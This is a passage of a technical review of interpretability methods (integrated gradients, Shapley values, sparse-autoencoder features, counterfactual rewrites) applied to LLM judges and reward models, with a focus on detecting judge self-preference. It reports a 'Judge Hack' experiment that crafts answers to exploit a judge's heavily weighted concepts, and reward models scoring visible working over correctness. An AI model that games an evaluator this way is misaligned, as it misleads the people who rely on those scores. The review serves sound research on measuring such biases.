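Training on these shares worked better than the standard method of giving the whole answer a single reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 instead of 65.9 on the ResearchQA benchmark. This is only weak evidence that the word scores are faithful, since they can be useful for training without accurately describing how the judge reached its verdict. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, so it was assessing text very close to its own, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure self-preference.

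### Integrated gradients

Gradients can miss an important feature once its effect has levelled off. Suppose a judge's preference score rises by 0.45 for each of the first two headings in an answer and stays flat after that. If the answer has five headings, they have added 0.90 to the score, but the gradient is zero because a slight change in the number of headings would make no difference.

*Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input, the *baseline*, to the actual input. In the example, the path runs from zero headings to five. The gradient is 0.45 for the first two fifths of the path and zero afterwards, so it averages 0.18. Multiplying by five headings gives the full 0.90. For a token with embedding e and baseline ẽ, the formula is

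IGₜ = (eₜ − ẽₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(ẽ + α(e − ẽ))/∂eₜ dα

The scores add up to f(e) − f(ẽ), a property called *completeness*. Implementations replace the integral with a finite sum, so this equality holds only approximately. Each term in the sum needs a forward and a backward pass.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used between 5 and 20 steps. Their target was the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred answer:

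f(x) = ln P(preferred answer | x) − ln P(dispreferred answer | x)

In tests on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the prompt tokens with the most negative scores made the models favour the preferred answer more strongly, and removing those with the most positive scores had the opposite effect. The signs were therefore informative about whether a token pushed the model towards the preferred answer or away from it. To use the same target on a judge, researchers would put both texts in the prompt and replace the two answers with the letters A and B.

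The extra computation doesn't always produce better scores. Liu and colleagues compared attribution methods on six language models, using a dataset of passages missing their final word and a dataset of translations. They blanked out the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Gradient times embedding matched or beat integrated gradients in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was largest for Gemma-3 1B on the missing-word task, where gradient times embedding scored 1.56, integrated gradients 0.69 and random removal 0.42. Integrated gradients was clearly better for Gemma-3 4B on translation, scoring 1.34 to 1.17.

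### Shapley values

A *Shapley value* is a fair share of a joint result, an idea that Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. Imagine hiding all the words of a text and revealing them one at a time in a random order. Each word changes the score when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. If n is the number of words and v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are visible, then word i receives

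φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up reward model and the sentence "I like apples".

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I like | 0.9 |
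| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like apples | 1.7 |
| I like apples | 2.1 |

Three words can appear in six orders. "Like" comes first in two of them and adds 0.5 each time. It comes after "I" alone in one order, adding 0.6, and after "apples" alone in another, adding 0.5. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.8. The average is 3.7 / 6, or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.32 for "I" and 1.17 for "apples", and the unrounded shares add up to 2.1.

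The words' Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the score with every word hidden. Two words with interchangeable effects get equal values, and a word that never changes the score gets zero. When two scores are added together, each word's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four conditions.

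Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of visible words, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations for a 100-token summary. In their experiments, Koo and colleagues instead computed Owen values, which treat words in nested groups. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the length, to about 10,000 for 100 tokens. Owen values depend on the grouping and generally differ from Shapley values.

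Koo and colleagues used the resulting word scores to train chatbots, with mixed results. On one dataset, the trained model beat its starting point in 54.0% of comparisons, up from 48.7% with a single reward per answer. On another, the win rate fell from 57.6% to 53.8%. Distributing the reward across words according to the reward model's attention weights beat the single reward on both datasets, with win rates of 51.4% and 61.4%. Since attention has little support as an explanation, better training results evidently don't show that an attribution method is more faithful.

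*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) objects in principle to using Shapley values for words, because they assume players in no particular order, and swapping two words usually changes what a sentence means. Keeping each visible word in its original place, as Koo and colleagues do, makes the calculation well defined. Each Shapley value then describes a word's effect at that position in that sentence, and is little guide to its effect elsewhere.

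Both problems become easier when a few larger factors are scored instead of individual words. Ten describable features have only 1,024 combinations. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) applies Shapley attribution to judges that work through a checklist. It concludes that the checklist's content determines how strict the judge is, while the choice of judge model and how the checklist is presented shift strictness by only a few points.

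### Different rules with the same shares

Dividing a score into shares can hide how features work together. Suppose the summary with a preference score of 0.90 is short and avoids hedging, and both features might matter. Here are three rules the judge might follow, with the preference score each would produce.

| Rule | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Shapley value of each feature |
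|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features are needed | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Either feature is enough | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Each feature adds half | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

When both features are needed, the first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.90. When either is enough, the first contributes 0.90 and the second contributes nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so its average contribution is 0.45 in both cases.

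Lengthening the summary and changing nothing else would have a very different effect under each rule. The preference would vanish if the judge required both features, stay at 0.90 if either was enough, and halve if the effects added up. The shares alone don't show which of these would happen, but the four scores used to calculate them do. A researcher can keep that information by reporting the scores as well, or at least the *interaction*, which is the score with both features, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It is 0.90 for the first rule, −0.90 for the second and zero for the third.

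Integrated gradients can have the same problem. Let x and y run from 0, when a feature is absent, to 1, when it is present. The function 0.9xy behaves like the rule that requires both features, and 0.9(x + y − xy) behaves like the rule that requires at least one. Starting from a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each feature 0.45 in both cases. Any method that treats the two features alike and makes their shares add up to 0.90 must do the same.

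The plain gradient distinguishes these two functions. With both features present, the gradient for each feature is 0.90 under the first function and zero under the second, which is exactly how much the score would fall if that feature were removed. These gradients add up to 1.80 and zero, so they can't serve as shares of 0.90, but the effect of removing a single feature is often what researchers want to know.

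### Baselines and masked texts

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both explain the difference between a model's score for a text and its score for a baseline, so the choice of baseline matters as much as the text. If researchers hid every word of the judge's own summary and left the other summary intact, the judge would probably prefer the intact one strongly, perhaps with a preference score of −4. The word scores would then have to add up to the original score minus the baseline score, which is 0.90 − (−4), or 4.90. Most of that total would explain why the judge prefers a summary to a blank space, rather than why it prefers its own summary to the other one.

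Hiding both summaries makes more sense. If the judge gets the same blank text twice, the preference score averaged over both orders is exactly zero, so the word scores add up to the 0.90 that needs explaining.

Word scores are a poor way to detect a preference based on length, because length is a property of the whole text. Masking usually replaces each word with a placeholder, so the text keeps its length. If a judge preferred its own summary purely because it was shorter, masking would leave that preference unchanged, and every word would get a score of zero. Deleting the words instead would let length affect the scores, but would spread its effect over all the words.

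Masked texts also differ from what the model normally reads. To score "apples" in the example above, a reward model has to rate answers such as "I [MASK] apples", although it was trained on ordinary answers. Most combinations for a 100-word text have dozens of words missing. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since an embedding halfway between a word and zero usually corresponds to no word. The model still scores these inputs, but the scores may reflect how it handles damaged text. Rewriting the text so that it stays natural avoids this problem but gives less precise control over what changes.

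### Checking whether word scores mean anything

The usual test removes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the output changes, but passing it can be weaker evidence for a method than it seems. Two of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested ignore the correct next word and score tokens by their effect on the model's confidence or on its predictions as a whole. In most settings, these methods matched or outperformed methods aimed at the correct word, even though the test measured that word's probability.

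A judge needs many words to make any comparison, and removing them could change its verdict even if they favour neither summary. A more informative test would check whether the preference score moves in the expected direction. Removing words that supposedly favour a summary should lower its score, and removing words that count against it should raise it. *GRAINS* used a removal test of this kind.

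Word scores can also reflect the biases of the method that produced them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared methods on classifiers built with ModernBERT, a smaller language model. Integrated gradients treated different positions in the text more evenly than plain gradients did, but tended to score full stops higher than commas. The study also found that the method whose explanations differed most from the others' was the most biased. If full stops scored highly in a judge's own summaries, a researcher could easily mistake the method's bias for the judge's preference for short sentences.

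A simple check is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, recompute the word scores and compare them with the originals. A random network has learned nothing about good summaries, so if its scores look much like the judge's, they must come from the method or the layout of the text and can't explain a learned preference. If the scores change completely, the originals do depend on what the model learned, but they may still misrepresent it.

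### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these problems have no general solution. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. A method is linear if, when a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

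The theorem concerns how the model would respond to a small change in a feature, such as whether the judge's preference would rise or fall if a summary were slightly longer. Suppose the preference score is zero for an empty summary, peaks at 60 words and then declines, and a 100-word summary scores 0.90. With an empty baseline and length as the only feature, completeness requires length to receive an attribution of +0.90. A reader could conclude that a longer summary would score higher, when it would score lower.

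Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with any complete and linear attribution method, two models can react to a change in the input in opposite ways and still have identical attributions. For any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. The model can behave as required near the input and then vary further away in whatever way produces the required attribution.

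The theorem expresses this through the error rates of a test that looks only at the attribution. *Sensitivity* is the rate at which the test detects a behaviour that is present, and *specificity* is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. In the worst case over all models in the class,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test guaranteed to detect 80% of real effects would give false alarms at least 80% of the time for some models without the effect. Someone who ignored the model and answered "yes" 80% of the time would do equally well.

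This is a worst case, and it does not imply that the attributions for a particular judge are wrong. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on standard datasets of tables and images. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and at detecting whether the output depended on it. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The results show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed models, but they give no error rate for judges because none of the networks was a language model.

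The proof also shows that gradients are useful for a narrow purpose. They reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature. Few questions about self-preference involve changes that small, since adding a sentence or removing a heading changes many embeddings at once. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

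*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two judges make almost the same choices, but one relies on length and the other on the number of headings, which tends to rise with length. A faithful ranking must put length first for one judge and headings first for the other, so it can't be stable across both. Declaring a tie would make the ranking stable but incomplete. Researchers can still study one fixed judge, but the ranking they find may not hold for the next version of the model, even if its verdicts hardly change.

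### Scoring every possible one-word answer

If answers are short enough, scoring every possible one can replace attribution. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. This method requires no baseline or masked text, and it gives a complete ranking of single-token answers to that question.

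The models disagreed considerably. One based on Gemma gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while one based on Llama, from the same developer, scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that the answers people rejected in the training data mentioned minority groups disproportionately often. A search limited to properties the researchers already suspected might well have missed this low score.

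More frequent words also tended to score higher. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for the question about the "best" thing ever, and in seven for the "worst". Positive words are common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The association was then significant in only two models for "best", but in eight for "worst". They suggest that reward models may inherit a preference for common words from the language models they are built on. The follow-up paper *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea of inheritance with controlled training experiments.

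The method is practical only for very short answers. A Llama 3 vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, and checking every possible summary is infeasible. Christian and colleagues searched longer answers with an optimisation method that looks for tokens with extreme scores, but it can't check every possibility. A high score for "love" as a complete answer also doesn't imply that adding the word to a news summary would improve the summary's score.

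### Word scores and self-preference

No published study appears to have applied token attribution directly to self-preference. The closest work is the attention analysis by Chen and colleagues, which doesn't attribute the choice to specific words, and the word scores in *Grad2Reward*, which come from a model judging text close to its own but were meant for training. A study could compute word scores for the same pair of summaries with two judges, one that wrote one of the summaries and one that wrote neither. Words that scored high only for the judge that wrote one of the summaries would be natural candidates for further tests.

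Even with better word scores, such a study could not show whether a judge favours a phrase itself or uses it to recognise its own writing. Suppose the judge often begins its summaries with "In a surprising move", and these words account for most of the 0.90. A perfectly faithful attribution could give them the same share under either explanation, because both effects start from the same words. To separate the two, researchers would have to put the phrase into other models' summaries, or look at what happens inside the judge after it reads those words.

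## Discovering the features that separate preferred from rejected texts

Feature discovery methods search thousands of judged pairs for properties that distinguish the preferred texts from the rejected ones. They can find properties of a whole text, such as its length or tone, which word scores can miss. They can also find properties that researchers don't already suspect and so would leave off a list drawn up by hand.

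*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied this approach to three judges: gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview. The judges chose between the responses in 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets (Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM). They agreed with people on 68% to 71% of the pairs and with one another on about 82%.

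The researchers randomised the order of the two responses so that position wouldn't be mistaken for a feature. This adds noise to the verdicts, especially for Claude, which chose the second response 61% of the time. They also left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would probably decide those comparisons and their method is unlikely to detect it. This makes the method hard to apply to maths and exam questions, which provide the most reliable gold labels for measuring self-preference.

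### Training a sparse autoencoder on the differences

An embedding can represent a whole text as well as a single token. Wedgwood and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and subtracted one response's vector from the other's:

d = e(A) − e(B)

Subtraction removes much of what the two responses share, such as their topic, and leaves their differences. But the individual numbers in d are not interpretable.

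A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that re-expresses a vector as a few active features chosen from a learned dictionary. It works in two steps:

z = W₁d + b₁, keeping only the largest entries and setting the rest to zero

d̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction d̂ as close as possible to d. The dictionary had 32 features, of which about four could be active for any one pair. With so few features, the network has to learn differences that recur across many pairs. The sign of each activation depends on which response shows the feature more. If response A has headings and response B hedges, the headings feature might have an activation of 1.3 and the hedging feature −0.8, while most of the others would be zero.

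The design comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), who built it to study human annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder that discards negative activations, as many do, learned the same property twice, once for each response. Allowing negative values solved the problem.

Enlarging the dictionary from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, describable features on Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but did not improve predictions of people's choices on average across the datasets tested. The size of the dictionary therefore sets the level of detail, and 32 is not the number of ways responses can differ.

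The autoencoder is trained without the judge's choices, so it learns how responses tend to differ, whether or not the differences affect those choices.

### Describing each feature and checking the description

At this stage a feature is only a column of numbers. To describe it in words, Wedgwood and colleagues showed gpt-5.1 the five pairs with the largest activations and asked what distinguished the responses. One feature received the description "directly fulfills the user's potentially sensitive request instead of refusing to answer".

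A second model, gpt-5-mini, then checked each description on 100 other pairs with large activations. For each pair, it chose which response fitted the description better, A, B or neither. If the description is accurate, these choices should match the sign of the activation. The researchers used a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how often chance would produce a match at least as good, and set a stricter threshold because they were testing many features. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.

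This test is fairly lenient because it uses only large activations, where the property should be easiest to see. Movva and colleagues drew 300 random pairs from all those in which a feature was active, and measured the correlation between the feature's activations and the checking model's answers. The average correlation was 0.33. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes a significance test corrected for 32 features, but a description with that correlation explains only about 3% of the variation in the activations. Movva and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs from across a feature's range.

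Some Community Alignment annotators had written down why they preferred a response. The autoencoder had never seen these explanations, so they provided a more independent check. In a sample of 5,000, a language model found that 60.4% mentioned at least one of the features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### From features to a judge's choices

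The last step is a regression of the judge's choices on the features. For each feature, Wedgwood and colleagues took the pairs in which it was active and fitted

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βD + γx)

where D is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, and x is the standardised difference in word count. They then calculated how much the predicted chance of choosing A changes when the feature switches from favouring B to favouring A:

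Δ win rate = average of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)]

If α is −0.2 and β is 0.4, then for two responses whose length difference is average (x = 0), the chance rises from 45% to 55%, a Δ win rate of 10 percentage points.

Comparing Δ win rates between judges and people shows where their preferences differ. All three judges favoured responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the ones that embraced uncertainty. Claude was the only judge to disfavour responses that took a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI. For the feature that captures fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing, the Δ win rates of Claude and gpt-5.1 were both about six points lower than people's. The main attraction of the method is that it can find preferences that would have been hard to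 guess in advance, such as the judges' preference for concrete structures.

### Readable features and accurate predictions

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of finding features. Two use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The supervised methods train a small neural network to predict the judge's choice, then look for features in the 32 numbers the network computes just before its output.

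They compared the predictions using the *AUC*, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a prediction gives response A a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where the judge chose A than in a random pair where it chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Features with a reliable description (of 32) | AUC for gpt-5.1 | AUC for Claude | AUC for Gemini |
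|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, then autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The features that people can interpret leave most of the judges' choices unexplained. They explain slightly less than the table suggests, because the AUC of 0.61 is based on all 32 features, including the 14 without a reliable description.

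Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the judges' choices depend on the embeddings in a strongly nonlinear way, which a regression on 32 features can't capture. The supervised network also had access to the prompt, but that is probably not the main reason for its advantage. When Movva and colleagues added prompts to their own predictions of human choices, the average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. The network may also have been trained on some of the pairs used to calculate its AUC, which would make the reported 0.81 too high. Wedgwood and colleagues describe separate training and test splits for the network and the regression, but don't state that both held out the same pairs.

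Human choices show a similar gap, though its size varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.672 for autoencoder features and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On LMArena the two were close, with 0.700 for the features and 0.716 for the reward model. On HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the features reached only 0.587, compared with 0.789 for the reward model. Finding no feature related to authorship is therefore weak evidence that authorship doesn't matter, since it could influence choices in ways the features fail to predict.

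### The preference of gpt-5.1 for OpenAI's responses

Wedgwood and colleagues report that gpt-5.1 chose responses written by OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Earlier OpenAI models wrote these responses, so strictly speaking this is a preference for the judge's model family rather than self-preference.

In about 25% of the pairs where gpt-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and the person did not, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing was active for the OpenAI response. The researchers conclude that this likely explains some of the discrepancy.

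The 25% can't support that conclusion without a base rate. With four of 32 features active in each pair, the average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs, and features related to refusal can be more common than that. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found a refusal feature in 16% of pairs and a feature for producing explicit content in 8%. If the harmful-request feature is active in 25% of all pairs with an OpenAI response, it is no more common in the disputed pairs and doesn't help explain them. If it is active in only 10% of all such pairs, it is two and a half times as common in the disputed ones and is worth investigating.

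gpt-5.1 gives less credit than people do for fulfilling a harmful request. This feature can help explain why gpt-5.1 chooses OpenAI responses more often than people do only if the OpenAI response refused and its rival fulfilled the request. In the reverse case, the feature should make gpt-5.1 less likely than people to choose the OpenAI response. The paper does not report how often the OpenAI response was the refusal.

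Even in the favourable case, the effect looks small. A Δ win rate of 20 points means the response with the property wins about 60% of the time and the other 40%, so having the property moves a response only half of Δ above 50%. The six-point difference between gpt-5.1 and people therefore adds about three points to a refusal's win rate. If OpenAI's response were the refusal in a quarter of all its comparisons, this would contribute 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points to a gap of 12. The estimate is rough because the feature may have a stronger effect in these pairs than on average, but the effect would have to be many times stronger to explain much of the gap.

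A regression could address the question more directly. Researchers would include a variable for whether an OpenAI model wrote the response, then add the discovered features and measure how much that variable's coefficient falls. Pagan and colleagues did something similar with the style of cover letters and found that little of the writer's influence remained.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

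A simpler way to find features is to ask a language model for them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of preferences into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question with specifics, and did not capture LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses. However, each method found features that the other missed.

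Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, applied the idea to judges and reward models as well as people. Gemini-1.5-Pro read batches of pairs from eight domains, including legal questions, food and software, and proposed concepts that might explain why one response won. After merging duplicates, the researchers had the same model mark each pair +1, −1 or 0 for each relevant concept, depending on which response fitted it better. They then fitted all the concepts together:

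P(A chosen) = σ(Σⱼ (bⱼ + sⱼ) xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the mark for concept j, bⱼ is a weight shared by all domains, and sⱼ is an adjustment for the domain in question. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

The regression correctly predicted 78% to 85% of the choices made by different judges, about 70% of those made by two reward models, and 65.5% of those made by people. "Accuracy" and "factuality" had some of the largest weights for GPT-4o but no weight in the human data. Calderon and colleagues suggest that people on internet forums reward expert-sounding answers but are less able to check them.

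High accuracy is easier to achieve with concepts like these because many of them are close to overall judgments of quality. For example, a model that has decided which response is more helpful has almost decided which is better. Consistent with this, the regression was most accurate for Gemini-1.5-Pro, the model that had marked the concepts. Calderon and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that their regression agreed with each judge more closely than any other judge did, so it must have captured something specific to each one. But learning that GPT-4o prefers accurate answers doesn't explain what makes an answer look accurate to it.

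Their best evidence comes from their Judge Hack experiment. They asked a language model to write new answers using the four concepts a judge weighted most heavily, then had the judge compare these with ordinary answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, Gemini-1.5-Pro gave the new answers a win rate of 85.9%, compared with 65.1% when the writer used four random concepts. For the reward model QRM, the win rates were 55.1% and 44.1%. This is stronger evidence than a regression because the experiment changed the texts themselves, but it doesn't isolate a cause, since asking for four concepts can change an answer's length, structure and content all at once.

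The human results also cast doubt on another finding by Wedgwood and colleagues. They found that gpt-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs for academic and legal questions, and concluded that the model's preferences differ sharply from the users'. Random choices would agree on 50%. Most of Calderon and colleagues' data also came from Reddit, and their judges agreed with people on about 63% to 66% of pairs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Calderon and colleagues chose responses of similar length and gpt-5.1 may prefer longer ones. But gpt-5.1 had 70% agreement on the main dataset, and accidentally reversing the labels would turn that into 30%. Someone should check for reversed labels before relying on the Reddit results.

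### Patterns in the data and patterns the model uses

When a feature is described in words, a model has to judge which texts have it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by counting list items. A pattern counts as a discovery only if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. The method can find length and formatting thresholds that a search of single words would miss, but it can't capture tone or empathy.

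On RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, UNMASK found that length and formatting distinguished the rejected answers in one subset, and that section headers helped distinguish them in another. It kept none of the 95 candidate patterns in a subset on following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so the findings describe the benchmark's labels, not a model's preferences.

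Their experiments on text classifiers show why the distinction matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on the same sentence pairs, then edited individual patterns out of the text to see whether the predictions changed. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. In film reviews, the patterns were mostly positive and negative adjectives, which raised the odds of the associated label about fivefold on average. Yet none of the 13 that the researchers could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. Properties that accompany a judge's own choices may likewise have no effect on those choices.

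With a reward model, researchers can also change the training data. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate on LMArena by 31 points. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. This shows that the original labels on those pairs helped cause its low safety accuracy. The experiment has no simple equivalent for a prompted judge, because its preferences can't be traced to a known set of labelled pairs.

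### Features from a separate model

The features that Wedgwood and colleagues found belong to the embedding model, which has no part in the judge's decision. They describe how the texts differ, but the judge may process those differences in another way or not use them at all. Its decision may also depend on something that the embedding barely represents. For instance, small habits of punctuation or phrasing could help a model recognise its own writing, but they change a text's meaning very little and might never appear among 32 features.

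Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and got very similar features, so the features are probably not quirks of one embedding. They still don't come from inside the judge, however. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) takes its features from inside the reward model that produces the scores, so researchers can also suppress a feature and see whether the score changes. Doing the same for a judge requires access to its activations, which the developers of gpt-5.1, Claude and Gemini don't provide.

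### Features that stand in for something else

An accurate description of a feature can still suggest the wrong reason for a preference. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others, apparently because the advice was irrelevant. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found sustainability advice in answers to people who had asked how to build a website or what to wear to a formal event. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

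Features taken from inside a model have the same problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 pieces of reasoning that received a high reward and 1,000 that received a low one. They selected the features that best distinguished the two groups, which gave a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none). This separation alone does not show that the features represent good reasoning.

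Simple checks suggested instead that the features mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, and one using word and phrase counts reached 0.83. Some of the separation also came from choosing the features and measuring their performance on the same texts. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced almost no separation, with a score of about 0.01.

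Nagilla and colleagues studied rewards for reasoning rather than a judge's comparisons, but their checks are easy to apply to both. Before calling a feature "rigour", researchers can test how well length, headings and lists predict the same choices.

### Features that occur together

Wedgwood and colleagues describe their Δ win rates as holding other features constant, but the formula in their appendix controls only for length. A feature's Δ win rate can therefore include the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. Suppose a judge is indifferent to bold text but prefers headings, so the response with more headings wins 60% of the time. If that response also has more bold text in 90% of pairs, the response with more bold text will win 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the time. The Δ win rate is then 20 points for headings and 16 for bold text.

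Fitting all the features together, as Calderon and colleagues do, can in principle give bold text a weight of zero. But only the 10% of pairs in which headings and bold text favour different responses can separate their effects. If there are few such pairs, the penalty on the weights may keep bold text and drop headings because of a small chance difference in the data. Researchers can create more pairs that separate the two effects by adding bold text to a response without changing its headings.

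## Rewriting texts to test a suspected feature

A *counterfactual rewrite* is a version of a text that changes one feature and is meant to keep the rest the same. Language models now write most of these rewrites, and they often change other features too.

### Adding and removing a feature

In RewardExplainer, He and colleagues combine a model that proposes features in words with a test of each proposal. They apply it to reward models. For a pair of responses, the procedure is:

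1. A language model called the explainer reads both responses and proposes features that might have earned one of them the higher score.
2. Another model checks that the higher-scored response has the feature and the lower-scored one lacks it, and marks the phrases that show this.
3. A rewriting model adds the feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, editing around the marked phrases.
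4. The reward model scores both rewrites. The explanation passes if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

In one example, a user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.81 to a worked solution that arrived at 24, and 2.39 to a bare answer of 4. The explainer's hypothesis was that the model gives higher scores to step-by-step solutions. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.59. Both answers are wrong, so the test showed that the model rewards visible working even when the result is incorrect.

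He and colleagues first trained the explainer on 4,825 explanations written by GPT-4o. They then tested its proposals on another 4,000 pairs and trained it to favour explanations that passed the test over those that did not. The trained explainer can propose features for a new pair without any rewriting, although its proposals still need testing.

### Earlier tests with a fixed list

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a response and rewrote the text around them, making the preferred response worse and the rejected one better. A rewrite that reversed the reward model's preference was called a *counterfactual*, and one that left it unchanged was called a *semifactual*.

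These tests can show that two models prefer the same response for different reasons. In one comparison, two reward models preferred a response that declined to give out private information about a phone number. Several edits to the response's manner, such as making it less appropriate or less assertive, reversed the first model's preference, while only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second's. This difference fits the models' training, since only the second had been trained on data about harmlessness.

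Jiang and colleagues summarise a model's sensitivity to an attribute by how often editing that attribute reverses a preference. This rate also depends on how close the two scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers a score by 0.5 reverses a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 2. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner from the HelpSteer2 dataset. They found reversing edits for both responses in 33% of these comparisons, compared with 69% and 80% on two other datasets. Larger gaps between the responses may explain part of the difference, though the HelpSteer2 responses were also much longer.

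RewardExplainer avoids this problem by using the change in score instead of a reversal. It can also propose features that nobody listed.

### What the success rates mean

He et al. compared sources of explanations on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. The table gives the share that passed in both directions. The trained explainer is a version of Qwen3-4B.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
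|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues, chosen by GPT-4o | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
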